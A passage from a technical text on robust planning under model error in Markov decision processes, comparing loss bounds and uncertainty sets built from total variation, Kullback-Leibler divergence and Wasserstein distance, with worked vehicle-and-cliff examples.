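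The continuity of the kernel is essential. In another counterexample, the true state jumps at random between −1 and 1 forever, but from any other point it moves to 0 and stays there. The agent chooses −1 or 1 and incurs a cost equal to the squared distance between its choice and the state. Under the true kernel, it can match the state every time and incur no cost. In the n-th model, the state lands 1/n short of −1 or 1, then moves to 0 and stays there, where every choice costs 1. This small displacement changes the whole future, as it could for a vehicle at the edge of a cliff, so the cost predicted by the model does not converge to the true cost as n grows.

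### Loss bounds in Wasserstein distance

Weak convergence describes behaviour in the limit, but a planner with one imperfect model needs to measure that model's error. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) uses Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the vehicle that stops 1 millimetre from where the model predicts, the Wasserstein distance is 1 millimetre.

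Their bounds need two constants. Moving the state by a distance x changes the reward by at most L_r x, and changes the distribution of the next state by at most L_P x in Wasserstein distance. A displacement x now can then change the reward t steps later by at most L_r L_Pᵗ x. Summing these effects with discounting gives L_r x/(1 − γL_P), as long as γL_P is below 1. If both the model and the true process satisfy these conditions and the kernel error is at most W, the planner's normalised loss is at most

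2γL_r W / (1 − γL_P).

If only the true process satisfies them, the bound is larger by a factor of the horizon.

Suppose the reward changes by 0.1 per metre and every transition lands 1 millimetre off. If the dynamics halve any displacement at each step, so that L_P = 0.5, the loss is at most about 0.0004 at any horizon. If displacements stay the same size, so that L_P = 1, the bound is 0.02 at a horizon of 100 steps and about 2 at 10,000 steps, which is too large to be useful. If displacements grow by 1 per cent per step, there is no bound beyond a horizon of about 101 steps.

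A problem with an irreversible catastrophe always falls into one of the worse cases. If a process has more than one absorbing state, L_P is at least 1 under any distance between states, because two absorbing states never move closer together. In the plant, S and C are both absorbing, so the Wasserstein bound grows with the horizon, as the total-variation bound does. Zhou and colleagues also prove bounds for long-run average costs, but these require either that all transitions share some common randomness or that the slope of the unnormalised values stays bounded as γ approaches 1. The plant meets neither condition, because the unnormalised values of S and C differ by 0.9 times the horizon.

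The advantage of Wasserstein distance is that the error measured in it shrinks with more data. For a uniform distribution on a 1-metre interval, about 100,000 samples reduce the average Wasserstein error of the empirical distribution to 1 millimetre, while its total-variation error remains 1. In d dimensions, for d of three or more, the Wasserstein error shrinks more slowly, and halving it takes about 2ᵈ times as many samples. Zhou and colleagues derive sample sizes for models learned from a single run and from a simulator.

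They also prove a bound that depends on neither distance. Let v₀ be the optimal values under the nominal kernel. The planner's normalised loss is at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × max over s and a of |E_P[v₀(s′)] − E_P₀[v₀(s′)]|,

where the two expectations are over the next state under the true and nominal kernels. Only errors that change the expected value of the next state count, so confusing two equally good outcomes is free. Total variation and Wasserstein distance are both ways to bound this difference without knowing the true kernel. The bisimulation metric builds the same idea into the distance between states.

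### Which errors each distance admits

The choice of distance also determines which kernels belong to an uncertainty set. Work in robust control has often used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

KL(P, P₀) = Σ P(s′) ln[P(s′) / P₀(s′)].

The divergence is infinite if P gives positive probability to a next state that P₀ rules out, so a set of kernels within a finite divergence of the nominal one never adds a transition. If one swaps the two kernels in the formula, the set can add transitions but can't remove any. The next table compares the distances for four errors. In the last three rows, the two possible outcomes are 1 metre apart.

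| Error | Total variation | KL(P, P₀) | KL(P₀, P) | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A certain landing point moves by 1 mm | 1 | infinite | infinite | 0.001 m |
| Accident with probability 0.001, impossible in the model | 0.001 | infinite | 0.0010 | 0.001 m |
| The same accident, one in a billion in the model | 0.001 | 0.0128 | 0.0010 | 0.001 m |
| Equal odds become 0.58 and 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.0129 | 0.0130 | 0.08 m |

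Kara and Yüksel note that convergence in Kullback-Leibler divergence is stronger than convergence in total variation. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius r lies inside a total-variation ball of radius √(r/2). But a Kullback-Leibler ball just large enough to include the accident in the third row also lets a probability of 0.5 shift by about 0.08. A planner who uses one radius for every row must therefore guard against large errors in the probabilities of common events to be protected against a small error in the probability of a rare one.

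Sets based on Wasserstein distance, which belong to the wider family of optimal-transport sets, allow new transitions, but moving probability farther uses up more of the radius. With a radius of 1 millimetre, the set allows every landing to shift by 1 millimetre, one in 100 to shift by 10 centimetres, or one in 1,000 to shift by a metre. If a cliff is a metre away, the set includes a kernel under which the vehicle falls once in 1,000 steps. A planner who knows that the vehicle never misses by much may find this too pessimistic. With the same radius, the second-order Wasserstein distance, which uses the square root of the average squared distance, allows only one landing in a million to miss by a metre, and a hard limit on each displacement allows none.

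A designer who uses KL(P, P₀) must therefore know every transition that can occur and give each a realistic probability in the model. Wasserstein distance requires a measure of distance between states under which nearby states have similar futures, even near a catastrophe. Such a measure is hard to justify for the plant, because the valve's appearance may not show how close D is to C. Total variation requires neither kind of knowledge. It suits rare errors that may lead to any state, but it is useless for a model that is always slightly wrong.

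Many machines have both kinds of error, and a designer can bound them separately. Suppose a landing falls within a distance r of the prediction with probability at least 1 − δ, and could be anywhere otherwise. If normalised value changes by at most L per metre near the predicted point, the expected value of the next state is wrong by at most δ + Lr. If all 3,000 independent test landings fall within r of the prediction, δ is below 0.001 with 95 per cent confidence. The designer can run those tests on flat ground if there is reason to believe the vehicle lands just as accurately near the cliff.
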